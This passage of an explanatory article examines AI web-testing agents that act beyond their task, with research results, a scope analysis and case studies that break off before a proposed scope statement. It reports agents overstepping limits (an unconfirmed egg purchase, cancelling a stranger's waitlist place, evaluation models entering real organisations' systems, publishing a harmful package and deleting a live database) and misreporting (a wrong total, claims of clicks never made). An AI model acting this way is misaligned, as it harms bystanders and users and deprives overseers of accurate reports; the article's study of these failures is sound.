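# AI web-testing agents that act outside their task: unplanned purchases, external sites and the measures that limit them

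## How AI agents test web applications, and what counts as leaving the task

A web-testing agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser and look for faults in a web application, such as an online shop or a booking site. Human testers do this by hand. In an online shop, for example, they sign in, put something in the basket, apply a discount code and check the total. This is slow and must be repeated for every new version of the site, so companies have long tried to automate it with scripts that replay a fixed list of clicks and crawlers that try every link they find. With a language model, a person can describe the goal of a test in ordinary English, and the program works out the clicks.

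An AI agent that can work out how to complete a checkout can also make a purchase nobody wanted. It can follow a link to another company's site, open an account there, or send a message that a real person has to answer. Developers limit such actions mainly by instructing the agent, by checking each action before the browser carries it out, or by confining the agent to a test environment where its mistakes do little harm. Knowing what the agent does at each step, and when a step falls outside its task, helps in comparing these measures.

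### The testing loop

Autonomous testing tools explore a site in a cycle. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle's general form for the graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons and forms that a visitor sees. *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the cycle that runs on a language model.

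The browser opens the first page of the application under test. The agent records the page, usually as a screenshot together with the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of links, buttons and fields. It puts this record into a prompt, along with the task and a list of the actions so far. The model returns a single next action, such as clicking a particular button, and a browser-automation library such as Playwright carries it out. The agent then records the changed page and repeats the cycle until the model indicates that the task is complete or time runs out.

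In one of the agents that Chevrot and colleagues built, the model picks an element from a multiple-choice list of those on the page, then picks one of five operations: click, select, type, press enter, or stop. There is no separate operation for buying or sending, so a click that jumps to the sidebar has the same form as a click that places an order. The two can be distinguished only by the model's reading of the page or by another program that checks the click before it happens.

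### Scripts, crawlers and agents

A scripted test names each element it will touch, typically by a selector, an expression that picks out one element by its place or label in the DOM. If a developer renames the search field, the selector finds nothing and the test fails even though the site works, and somebody has to repair the script. Chevrot and colleagues give this upkeep as the main reason to want something better. But an advantage of such a brittle script is that it does only what its author wrote, and it usually just stops when the page isn't what the author expected.

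Crawlers explore an application without a list of steps. The simplest click at random. Crawljax, a much-studied example, maps the pages it has seen, tries each component it has not yet tried, and finishes when none are left. WebExplor uses reinforcement learning to make clicks that led to new pages more likely and clicks that led nowhere less likely. These tools will click anything, but forms tend to block them. For example, a checkout that rejects a nonsense postcode keeps a random clicker from reaching the next page. According to Liu and colleagues, getting past forms is one of the main things language models improve. A model can enter a plausible address that the form accepts, so it can explore further, which in a shop includes reaching the page with the order button.

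Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of crawlers with explorers driven by language models. No category did best on all three measures: code coverage, state coverage and failures found.

Testing agents have the most freedom in exploratory testing, where the tester has no fixed script and decides what to try next based on what just happened. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied exploratory testing on Android apps and describes a problem that probably affects web agents too. Most agents that operate screens are trained with rewards for finishing the task, so when they meet a dead button, they look for another route to the goal and don't report the fault. On 143 tasks built around 26 real defects, the best existing agent reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false reports) of 33.35%. Gao and colleagues' own system, which separates navigation from anomaly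 detection, reached 48.90%.

An agent's habit of finding another route to its goal is bad for testing because it hides faults. It may also take the agent somewhere nobody planned, such as through a help desk or a second account. Some detours are deliberate, though. GUITester's planner adds steps that probe unusual behaviour, because the shortest path through an app misses many defects.

### What the test agents have achieved

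Chevrot and colleagues, of the French testing company Smartesting and the LaBRI laboratory, published an early measurement of how well such agents test. They used three web applications that run offline: a classified-ads site, a discussion forum and a shop. Four professional testers wrote 62 test cases that a working site should pass. The researchers altered some of these to make 51 that should fail, for example by including a click on a "Cancel" button that does not exist. A good agent stops at that step and reports the problem.

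One study compared two designs, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. SeeAct-ATA puts everything into a single prompt. PinATA splits the work among an orchestrator that tracks progress through the test, an actor that clicks and types, and an assertor that checks the result against a screenshot. The strictest measure, "true accuracy", counts only correct verdicts. If a test should fail, the agent must also fail it at the right step. On this measure, SeeAct-ATA scored 0.40 and PinATA scored 0.61.

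PinATA caught 88% of the failing cases but passed only 57% of the cases that should pass, so it raised a false alarm on more than four working tests in ten. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o it caught 94% and passed 47%. (In their abstract Chevrot and colleagues give the 94% as specificity, which would mean few false alarms. Their own tables and conclusion show that it is sensitivity, which means few missed faults.)

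Those models and their scores are long out of date, but the failure analysis is more relevant today. In 26 cases, PinATA disagreed with the human tester no matter which of three models it used. Unnecessary actions with side effects caused five of these disagreements. One test of the shop included a deliberately wrong expectation, a red heart on the page. Instead of reporting a failure, the agents made needless visits to other pages.

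The figure of five excludes stray clicks in runs that still ended with the right verdict, so it doesn't measure how often agents stray. The side effects it counts disrupted the test itself. The shop was an offline copy that the researchers reset before every run, so nothing was delivered.

Results have since improved a good deal. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from the model's unreliability as a judge. They showed five language models the same screenshot of a shopping cart, ten times each, and asked whether the cart held only one item. They got seven distinct answers. Such small errors add up over a long test. If each step is independently correct with probability $p$, all $n$ steps are correct with probability $p^n$. At 98% a step, a thirty-step test is correct throughout only about 55% of the time.

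WebTestPilot, a system by Teoh and colleagues, turns each expected result into a short piece of program code. After a click on "Add to cart", for example, the code compares the cart before and after and checks that the subtotal has risen by exactly the price of the new product. The researchers tested the system on four open-source applications, including the shop software PrestaShop, to which they had added 100 bugs modelled on real bug reports. WebTestPilot completed 99% of the tasks, and both its precision (the share of reported bugs that were real) and its recall (the share of real bugs that it reported) were 96%. The strongest of the three rival systems scored 70 percentage points lower on precision and 27 lower on recall. WebTestPilot also found eight further bugs when it was used at a company that makes a no-code platform.

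WebTestPilot achieved these strong results while working from a written requirement, which specifies the feature to test and the expected outcome. The results are weak evidence about an agent whose only instruction is to explore the application.

### What it means to leave the task

The owner of a small online shop might give an agent only the instruction to "explore the checkout and report faults". The shop's pages could link to a payment provider, a courier's parcel-tracking site, a newsletter form, and a support chat staffed by an employee.

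The scope of a test is the sites, accounts, data and kinds of action that the person who ordered it has authorised. This owner would probably let the agent browse the whole shop, fill and empty baskets, type in an invented address, try expired discount codes and go as far as the payment page. She would not want it to place a real order or have a support employee answer its questions. Testers call a short written mission for one session a charter, and her six-word charter includes very little of this.

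An out-of-scope action is one that the scope does not authorise, whether or not it does harm. A side effect is a change to the world that the test did not need and nobody asked for. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent that opens the courier's staff login page and leaves again has gone out of scope without changing anything. If an agent puts the last pair of boots in a basket, as the owner wants, and the shop reserves stock for open baskets, the side effect is that a customer sees "sold out".

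An agent in this shop can overstep in four ways:

- It can go to another site. It follows the tracking link and starts testing the courier's parcel search, although the courier never agreed to a test.
- It can spend money. It presses "Place order" with a card that works.
- It can use outside services or contact people. It signs up an invented address for the newsletter, and the address turns out to belong to somebody, or it opens the support chat and describes the fault to whoever answers.
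- It can alter data that others rely on. It uses up a discount code that works only once, or cancels an order in an account that a colleague also uses.

One click can have several effects. Placing an order spends money, lowers the stock count that other customers see, and leads a warehouse worker to pack a box.

The simplest rule would be to forbid the agent to leave the shop's own domain, which a program can enforce by comparing addresses, without judging what a page is for. As a definition of overstepping, however, this rule would include some actions that are part of the task and miss some that are not.

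| Action | Leaves the shop's domain? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Put an item in the basket | No | Yes |
| Open the courier's tracking link to see whether it loads | Yes | Yes |
| Continue to the payment provider and check the amount shown | Yes | Yes |
| Fill in a claim form on the courier's site | Yes | No |
| Place an order with a working card saved in the account | No | No |
| Write to the support chat in the corner of the shop's page | No | No |

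The owner wants to know about a dead tracking link, and the agent can't find one without sending a request to the courier's site. Link checking of this sort is routine. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, notes that the HEAD request, which asks for information about a page without the page itself, is often used to test links. The claim form is on the same courier's site, but testing the shop's checkout doesn't require filling it in. The real purchase, the worst action in the table, takes place on the shop's own site. Whether an action counts as leaving the task therefore has to depend on what it does and whether the owner authorised it, rather than on the address of the site.

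### The older form of the problem

Web engineers faced a similar problem with search-engine crawlers long before language models, and they addressed it by marking requests by type. Every HTTP request carries a method, and Fielding calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, so that the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, the ordinary request for a page, is safe, as are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. POST, which typically submits a form, is not. The distinction is meant to let automatic programs fetch pages without risk of causing harm. *Safe interactions*, a slide by the web's main standards body, W3C, makes this the publisher's responsibility and says it is wrong to publish a link that signs people up to a mailing list or charges their credit card when they follow it.

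"Safe" describes what the client asks for, and the server may still do more. Fielding gives the example of a click on an advertisement, which is a safe request but often charges the advertiser. An agent that checks whether a shop's advertisements lead to the right page could therefore cost the shop a small amount without submitting a form. The standard does not hold the client accountable for such side effects.

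The scheme also depends on site owners keeping to it, and in May 2005 it became clear that many did not. Google had just released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the software company 37signals' weblog, Signal v. Noise, describes the effect on Backpack, the company's new personal organiser. Users had reported that their pages were disappearing, and the company found that the accelerator was fetching every link on the page, including the ones marked "delete this". Backpack showed an "Are you sure?" box before a deletion, but the box was a script in the page, and the accelerator ignored it and requested the link.

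Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported the deletions for the trade magazine eWeek and asked Google about them. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, at first thought most such reports were unsubstantiated. She said the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address because Google assumed that links which perform a function would normally contain one, but she acknowledged that this might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that a deletion should use a button instead of a link. The diagnosis came from 37signals itself, and one commenter on its post tried the accelerator on his own administration pages and lost nothing. But another user told Hicks that the program kept signing him out of his email, apparently by fetching the sign-out link.

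Commenters on the post argued about who had broken the rules. Under the standard of the time, GET requests "should not" do anything but retrieve. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that "should not" allows exceptions for good reasons, and that many developers thought a login page was one, because crawlers had never gone behind it. The accelerator, however, ran on the user's own machine, so it had access to whatever the signed-in user could see. Fielding's text is stricter with site owners. If an address contains an unsafe action, such as "page?do=delete", the owner must disable that action for safe requests.

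Like Google Web Accelerator, a web-testing agent works behind the login, but it is harder to stop. If 37signals had used buttons instead of links for deletion in Backpack, the accelerator would have skipped them because it only followed links. An agent told to explore Backpack would have pressed the delete button to see whether it worked, and might well have answered "yes" in the confirmation box.

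An agent may also repeat an action, as WebTestPilot is designed to do when a check on the action's result fails. This is harmless in a disposable copy of a shop, but in a live shop, pressing "Place order" again could create a second order. Fielding warns clients against automatically repeating requests when doing so may repeat their effect.

The shop's owner also cannot simply block every unsafe HTTP method, because adding an item to the basket and placing the order both normally use POST. HTTP methods separate requests that read data from those that change it, but they don't indicate which changes a checkout test needs and which it must avoid.

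## Recorded cases of agents acting beyond their task

The clearest public report of a web-testing agent causing trouble outside its task concerns email. Replit sells an AI agent that builds web applications from a description in ordinary English and then tests them. *Critical bug*, an undated user post on the company's community forum, describes how the agent tests the sign-up page. The agent fills in the form with an invented address, such as name@test.com or name@seller.test, and the application sends a confirmation email, as it would for any new customer.

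The user's application sent its mail through the user's account with Amazon's email service. The invented addresses had no mailboxes, so the messages bounced. Email providers watch for bounces because spammers write to many dead addresses, and they can stop a customer with too many bounces from sending any mail. The user feared this but didn't report that it had happened.

The agent arguably did nothing wrong, because testing a sign-up form requires filling it in, and the bounces were a side effect of that in-scope action. The trouble came from the live mail account behind the form. Nobody can recall a sent email, and the user knew of no way to stop the next one except to ask Replit to provide working mailboxes reserved for tests. The evidence is one person's complaint, but there is little reason to doubt it because the mechanism is so ordinary.

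Replit's user guide *Stripe payments* describes a safer way for developers to test a checkout, using a sandbox from the payment company Stripe and a standard test card that moves no money. In a benchmark of how well agents build payment pages, Stripe asked them to check one of their own changes by completing a test purchase in the browser. The purchases they made were simulated, and Stripe had asked for them.

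There seems to be no well-documented public case of a web-testing agent making an unwanted real purchase or leaving the application under test to open accounts elsewhere. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. A developer whose agent places an order in her own shop can quickly cancel it and has little reason to tell anyone. Many test agents also work on copies of applications, like the offline shop that Chevrot and colleagues reset before every run.

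*Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges*, a related report from software development, describes a Replit user's application that relied on Amadeus, an outside service that charges for use beyond a free quota. A bug quickly used up the quota, and the user received no warning. The user expected a large bill but had not received one at the time of writing. The agent was building an application rather than testing one, and the user may never have owed anything.

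The other report involves a much greater loss. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to generate sample data for tests on his own machine. The agent reportedly ran the project's tests and then emptied the table of users to clean up. The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one, so the agent deleted real customers' records. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. This was a coding agent working without a browser, but web testers also create accounts and delete them afterwards.

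### Shopping, booking and selling agents

Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser, made the best-documented unwanted purchase by a web agent. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and it bought the eggs. He described the incident in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

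Operator needed to be signed in to grocery delivery services to see their prices, so Fowler gave it his logins without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

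Operator bought eggs for $13.19, more than twice the price on Mercato. Delivery, priority, service and bag fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. It declined an Instacart membership. Nothing stopped the order, and the eggs arrived at Fowler's door.

OpenAI's rules for Operator required it to ask the user before any significant or irreversible action, specifically including purchases, but it didn't ask Fowler. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that it knew of other cases. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

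The evidence for this case is strong, since Fowler had the card alert, an itemised bill, a photograph of the eggs and an admission from the developer. Operator is now an old product, so the case can't show how often a current agent would do the same. But web testers often face the same situation. Fowler had let Operator fill a basket to see the final price, as anyone testing a checkout would, and the order button is usually close to the total. Operator also reported the wrong total, so a person who relied on its report alone would have had the price wrong by almost $12.

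An agent can also commit its user to a payment without going through a shop's checkout. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* gives an example, citing the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The head of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. CBS News doesn't say whether Heyneman had to pay. It also doesn't quote his prompt, so it's hard to judge how far the agent departed from his instructions.

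Meta's agent Muse did something similar in September 2026, but under a permission that its user had granted. The tech reviewer Matt Robb was using it to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026), drawing on his posts and screenshots, reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup time, all without his knowledge. The buyer waited about twenty minutes, received messages from Robb's account suggesting that he had arrived, and left without the keyboard. A bad review followed. Muse then apologised from Robb's account and tried to arrange another meeting, until Robb told it not to agree to any pickup without his explicit confirmation.

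According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. He had thought it would still ask him about offers. Robb kept his keyboard, but the buyer still has his address. Meta denied that Muse had breached any privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer. Whether Muse exceeded its scope therefore depends on whether Robb's permission is judged by the option he chose or by what he thought it meant.

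### The gym waitlist

In the gym case, an agent harmed a stranger by running a test. Andrew Bird, who works in AI in Melbourne, used OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an AI agent tasks by chat message. His agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had already managed his email and calendar and booked restaurants for him. The events took place in April 2026 and became news in August, when ABC News in Australia reported them, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC story.

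Bird asked the agent to book him into pilates classes that filled up quickly. The agent found that the gym's system accepted reservations well before booking was due to open, and it used this to book him in. Accounts differ on whether it booked weeks or months ahead. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an agent that cancelled another person's place on a waitlist. The agent told its user, Bird, that the system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", it wrote, adding that the cancellation had gone through and Bird was now third. Bird told it to reverse the cancellation, but it replied that it couldn't add the other person back. He then had it write a security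 report to alert the gym's owners.

As The Indian Express (2026) stresses, Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone or to exploit the flaw, and the cancellation was clearly out of scope. But his request was hard to meet fairly, because people move up a waitlist when those above them leave or when somebody lets them jump the queue. Bird also knew by then that the agent had got around the booking window, and he could have told it to stay within the gym's rules. By his own account, he regarded the episode as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

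The flaw was serious, and a web-testing agent that found it would have done its job well. Testers usually confirm such a flaw by setting up two accounts of their own and trying to cancel one account's booking from the other, which gives the same information without taking away a stranger's place. The agent instead cancelled a real customer's booking, and it did not check whether the cancellation could be undone until Bird asked.

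The evidence for this case is weaker than for the egg case. Bird's account is detailed and plausible, but no outside party appears to have confirmed it. It rests on his statements and his messages with the agent, some of which appear in the Australian Computer Society's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, although according to the agent, the system had no check on cancellations to bypass. Bird works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. He has deleted his original blog post without explaining why, and he declined to be interviewed by the BBC. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had answered Engadget's request for comment when it published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

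### Security-testing agents

Security-testing agents also look for faults, but they have instructions to break in, and developers often evaluate them with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Their record is therefore a poor guide to how often a web-testing agent would act beyond its task, but it is still useful because the developers kept full logs and published what they found in them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but it set no limits on where to look. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies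 had left it connected to the internet.

Each incident involved a different model and ended differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company whose domain name matched the name of the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, and it carried on.
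- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the registry's own security checks removed it. Through one of those systems the model entered a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model entered one company's application. It later concluded from what it found there that the target was real, and stopped.

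The Mythos 5 run has the closest parallel to an unplanned purchase. To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider and opened both the email account and the publishing account. Nobody had asked it to open accounts or spend money, and it took each step only because the previous one had hit an obstacle.

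The organisations can replace stolen passwords, but they can't take back data that a model has already extracted. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed the intrusions. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July only because a similar disclosure from OpenAI had prompted it to review 141,006 old runs.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in this explanation, but it fits most of the details. It fits the Opus 4.7 runs least well, because that model continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

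The research model that stopped by itself was the newest of the three. Anthropic warns against reading much into a pattern across three incidents, but its later work partly supports the idea that newer models behave better. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mint reports that a September review also found a fourth real incident, from January 2026.

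In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case with the same testing partner, Irregular. Irregular had made up a target for an exercise, but the target's name matched a real domain. The model had been told that it was offline, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model entered the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular paused the evaluations. It had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

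Irregular traced related incidents at several laboratories to the same test environment, so the two companies' disclosures are not independent evidence about their models. The disclosures show how different models behaved in one faulty set-up. OpenAI's statement also covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, but in those the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose.

A model can access restricted parts of a site even when its task doesn't involve security. Mint also reports OpenAI's disclosure that an internal model had trouble finding public statistics and accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials.

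### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Action beyond the task | What ended it | Could anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit emails (web tester) | Test an application | Real emails to dead addresses | No fix reported | No | One user's post, *Critical bug* |
| Lemos's database (coding agent) | Generate sample data | Emptied the live table of users | Nothing | Only from a backup | Engineer's report in the AI Incident Database |
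| Operator's eggs (shopping agent) | Find cheap eggs | Bought them for $31.43 | Nothing | No sign of a refund | Strong: first-hand in The Washington Post, admitted by OpenAI |
| Davos slot (errand agent) | Get a speaking slot | Secured one for $30,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Second-hand, CBS News |
| Gym waitlist (booking agent) | Move the user up the list | Cancelled a stranger's place | The user objected | The agent could not | User's account and messages, TechSpot |
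| Muse's keyboard sale (selling agent) | Handle a listing | Gave out an address and arranged a pickup | A new instruction | The sale fell through, but the buyer has the address | User's posts, Daily Pakistan |
| Claude models (security testers) | Find hidden information in a simulation | Entered three real organisations | One model stopped; a registry removed another's upload | Partly | Developer's review of its logs, Anthropic |
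| OpenAI model (security tester) | Find hidden information in a simulation | Entered a real website | Ended before the audit did | Unclear | Developer's statement, OpenAI |

These cases became public because somebody noticed them and chose to report them, so they can't show how common such actions are. By May 2026 a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, held 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of tasks that went well. Anthropic's review found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to an agent that tests an online shop, because the review counted only break-ins and many of the runs may never have had a working internet connection.

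In most of these cases the agent had live access that its task didn't require. Fowler wanted prices, but the login that showed them also gave Operator a working card. The Replit agent needed a sign-up form to fill in, and the form was connected to a real mail account. Bird's agent did need his gym account, but the booking system let that account cancel other people's places. The security-testing agents started without credentials for the real organisations, but could find them through an open internet connection.

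Many of the tasks also named a result, such as getting a speaking slot or moving up a waitlist, and left the method open. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, made this point about the Anthropic incidents in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. He said people who give an AI a goal and let it decide how to get there shouldn't be surprised by actions that satisfy the goal but fall outside the scope they had in mind. This explains the Davos and gym cases fairly well, but the egg purchase less well, because "find" doesn't mean "buy" and OpenAI had already told Operator to ask before purchases. A more precise task wouldn't have helped the Replit user, since the agent had to submit the form.

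Several agents treated a live system as a test one, usually after a person had made the same mistake. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had prompts that wrongly described them as offline, and Lemos's agent used a database address that the project's settings marked as the one for tests. But nobody had told the gym agent that the waitlist was a simulation, and it still "tested" the cancellation on a real customer.

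## The case for limiting the agent by instruction

When Andrew Bird asked his agent to move him up a gym waitlist, he didn't mention the other people on it. One more sentence in his request might have protected them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, warns that without guidance Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Bird's agent, may take actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. Its sample prompt lets the model take local, reversible actions but tells it to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to undo or visible to others. Cancelling a stranger's place is all three, so an agent that followed the prompt would have asked Bird first.

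### Judgement and rules

The main argument for relying on instructions is that exploratory testing needs judgement. Such testing draws on the tester's knowledge, experience and intuition, according to the UK government's *Exploratory testing*. Listing the permitted clicks in advance turns it back into a scripted test. For example, a shop's checkout might apply a discount code a second time if the customer presses the browser's back button. An agent restricted to listed clicks would miss this fault if nobody had thought to include that step.

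Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They write that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, whereas good judgement can adapt to new ones. They compare Claude to an experienced professional, whom people trust to work without a rigid checklist. They accept that firm rules are better in some cases, including those where errors would have very serious consequences.

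Askell and colleagues also try to explain any rules they set, and Anthropic advises developers to do the same because Claude can generalise from an explanation. An agent told only "don't order the boots" might order a scarf. If it knows that a warehouse worker packs every order, it has a reason not to place one, whatever is in the basket.

Human testers already work from short instructions. *Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000) describes testers who worked in uninterrupted sessions of about ninety minutes, each with a charter, and then discussed the results with a test manager. One charter reads "Analyze MapMaker's View menu functionality and report on areas of potential risk". It includes no rule against emailing the client's customers, because any sensible tester knows not to. The case for instruction assumes that a capable model knows such things too, or can apply them once told.

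More guidance can change how well an agent tests. In Visible Quality's *Benchmarking results* (2026), a professional tester compared several ways of testing the same faulty to-do-list application. GitHub Copilot, running Claude Opus 4.5, found 4 issues from a single prompt and 40 when the tester guided it with 14 prompts. A group of 57 human testers had found 13.5 on average. The comparison is informal and didn't measure whether the agent stayed in scope. The 14 prompts also directed Copilot to the application's code, so the wording wasn't the only difference. But the results suggest that a one-line task produces poor testing, apart from any risk.

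### How two practitioners write the limits

The developer alexanderop built explore-qa, a small program that sends AI agents through exploratory sessions on a website. A person writes a charter as a short text file. The program adds standing instructions and starts Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot, which operates the browser and writes a report. One charter covers the path from a product page to the basket on otto.de, a German online shop. It specifies a mobile screen, no login, a fresh session and a time box of about five minutes. It lists three risks to look for, including a consent banner that hides the button.

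These settings happen to limit the agent a good deal. Without a login, it has no saved card, and the mission ends at the basket. But they seem meant to focus the test, and the charter forbids nothing. The time box also seems fairly loose. When alexanderop ran this test with all three agents, they took about seven to nine and a half minutes.

In that comparison, Codex reported that the basket total failed to update when the quantity rose to two. It updated correctly in the other two agents' tests, and alexanderop concluded that Codex was wrong. All three had received the same prompt, so giving agents the same instructions doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same conclusions. They could also differ in how they interpret an instruction about scope.

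In *How It Works*, Wullie Trimble, who has worked in software testing for 26 years, describes building what he calls the Exploratory Testing Agent. His first prompt was a short paragraph telling the agent to test the website thoroughly. It grew to about 120 lines as he watched the agent fail and added directives to prevent each failure. For example, the agent sometimes finished after 10 to 15 of its 500 available steps, so Trimble told it to use at least a tenth of them and to go through a list of capabilities before stopping, confirming that it had tested each one or explaining why it couldn't. The agent also described clicks it had never made, so he told it to base every claim in its report on an actual interaction.

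The settings for each application add further limits. A role description specifies what a particular kind of user, such as an administrator, should be able to do. Scope directives specify what the agent should skip, such as form validation that other tests already cover. Each role also has its own step budget. Before Trimble added this guidance, an agent in a maintenance role could use 200 steps on pages it couldn't interact with.

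When a pop-up blocks the page, Trimble's agent tries buttons such as "Close" and "Cancel" before "OK" and "Accept", and it refuses browser permission requests. This makes it less likely to agree to something by accident, but it may still press "Accept" if the safer buttons don't work. "Cancel" might also be the riskier button in a box about cancelling an order. Trimble lists pop-up handling among the problems that prompts couldn't solve and that needed code around the model, so even his agent doesn't rely on instruction alone.

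Most of the limits in both accounts direct the agent's effort rather than define what it may do. An instruction to skip form validation saves steps but includes no warning that submitting a form could do harm. A shop owner could copy nearly all of these limits without telling the agent not to place an order. Neither alexanderop nor Trimble reports that an agent made a purchase.

The vendor testers.ai sets a clearer limit on payment. Its *Exploratory Agent* takes seven steps by default and at most 40, and stays on the site where it starts. In its "adversarial" mode, which looks for security faults, it stops at the frame containing Stripe's payment form. For another type of test, however, the vendor gives "compare three products, buy the cheapest" as an example of a realistic goal. The vendor says the agent does no real payment processing, but a shop that charges a saved card might never show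 the Stripe frame.

### Curiosity and scope

Both practitioners also tell their agents to be curious. The standing instructions in explore-qa are to "follow the trail even if it isn't in the scenarios" when the agent notices something unusual. According to alexanderop, most of the interesting findings come from such deviations. Trimble tells his agent in its prompt to "treat every piece of data you encounter during testing as a potential lead". He added this because the agent would see a customer organisation's short name on a page and move on, whereas a human tester would try putting that name into the web address.

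Trimble credits this one directive with his agent's deepest findings, including ways for one customer organisation to reach another's data and for users to gain permissions they shouldn't have. Removing the directive to keep the agent in scope would therefore risk missing such flaws.

The same directive could lead an agent outside its task in an online shop. If the address of an order page ends in an order number, the agent may try the next number. In a badly built shop, this opens another customer's order, including their name and home address. The shop's owner would want to know about the fault, but she never authorised anyone to read that customer's details. A parcel number is also data, and following it leads to the courier's site.

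Trimble's rule against stopping early could make an unplanned purchase more likely. If "place an order" is on the list of capabilities, the agent must test it or explain why it couldn't. The agent could cite a prohibition on orders as its explanation, but without a prohibition, the simplest way to satisfy the rule is to place the order.

Detailed instructions can also make testing worse. alexanderop warns that if a charter names more than three or four risks, the agent treats it as a checklist and stops exploring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly advises developers to describe the outcome and the constraints and let the model choose an efficient path, and it says that prompts written for older models often specify too much of the process. This advice need not conflict with Trimble's 120 lines, because it concerns detail about the method, and a prompt can be brief about how to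 test while stating precisely what the agent must not do.

A charter alone isn't suited to setting these limits, because it was never meant to grant or refuse permission. Bach told his testers that they could leave the charter if they found a problem that looked important. If a tester spent almost the whole session on something else, the manager rewrote the charter afterwards to fit the work. *Test Charters*, a Ministry of Testing glossary entry, describes a charter as helping testers notice when they are leaving it and decide whether that is acceptable. Human testers have a good idea of what would upset the client when they decide this, but an agent may not, so it needs a separate statement of scope. It can then leave the charter to follow a lead, as long as it stays within the scope.

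### A scope statement for the shop

The shop owner could keep "explore the checkout and report faults" as the charter and add the following scope statement:

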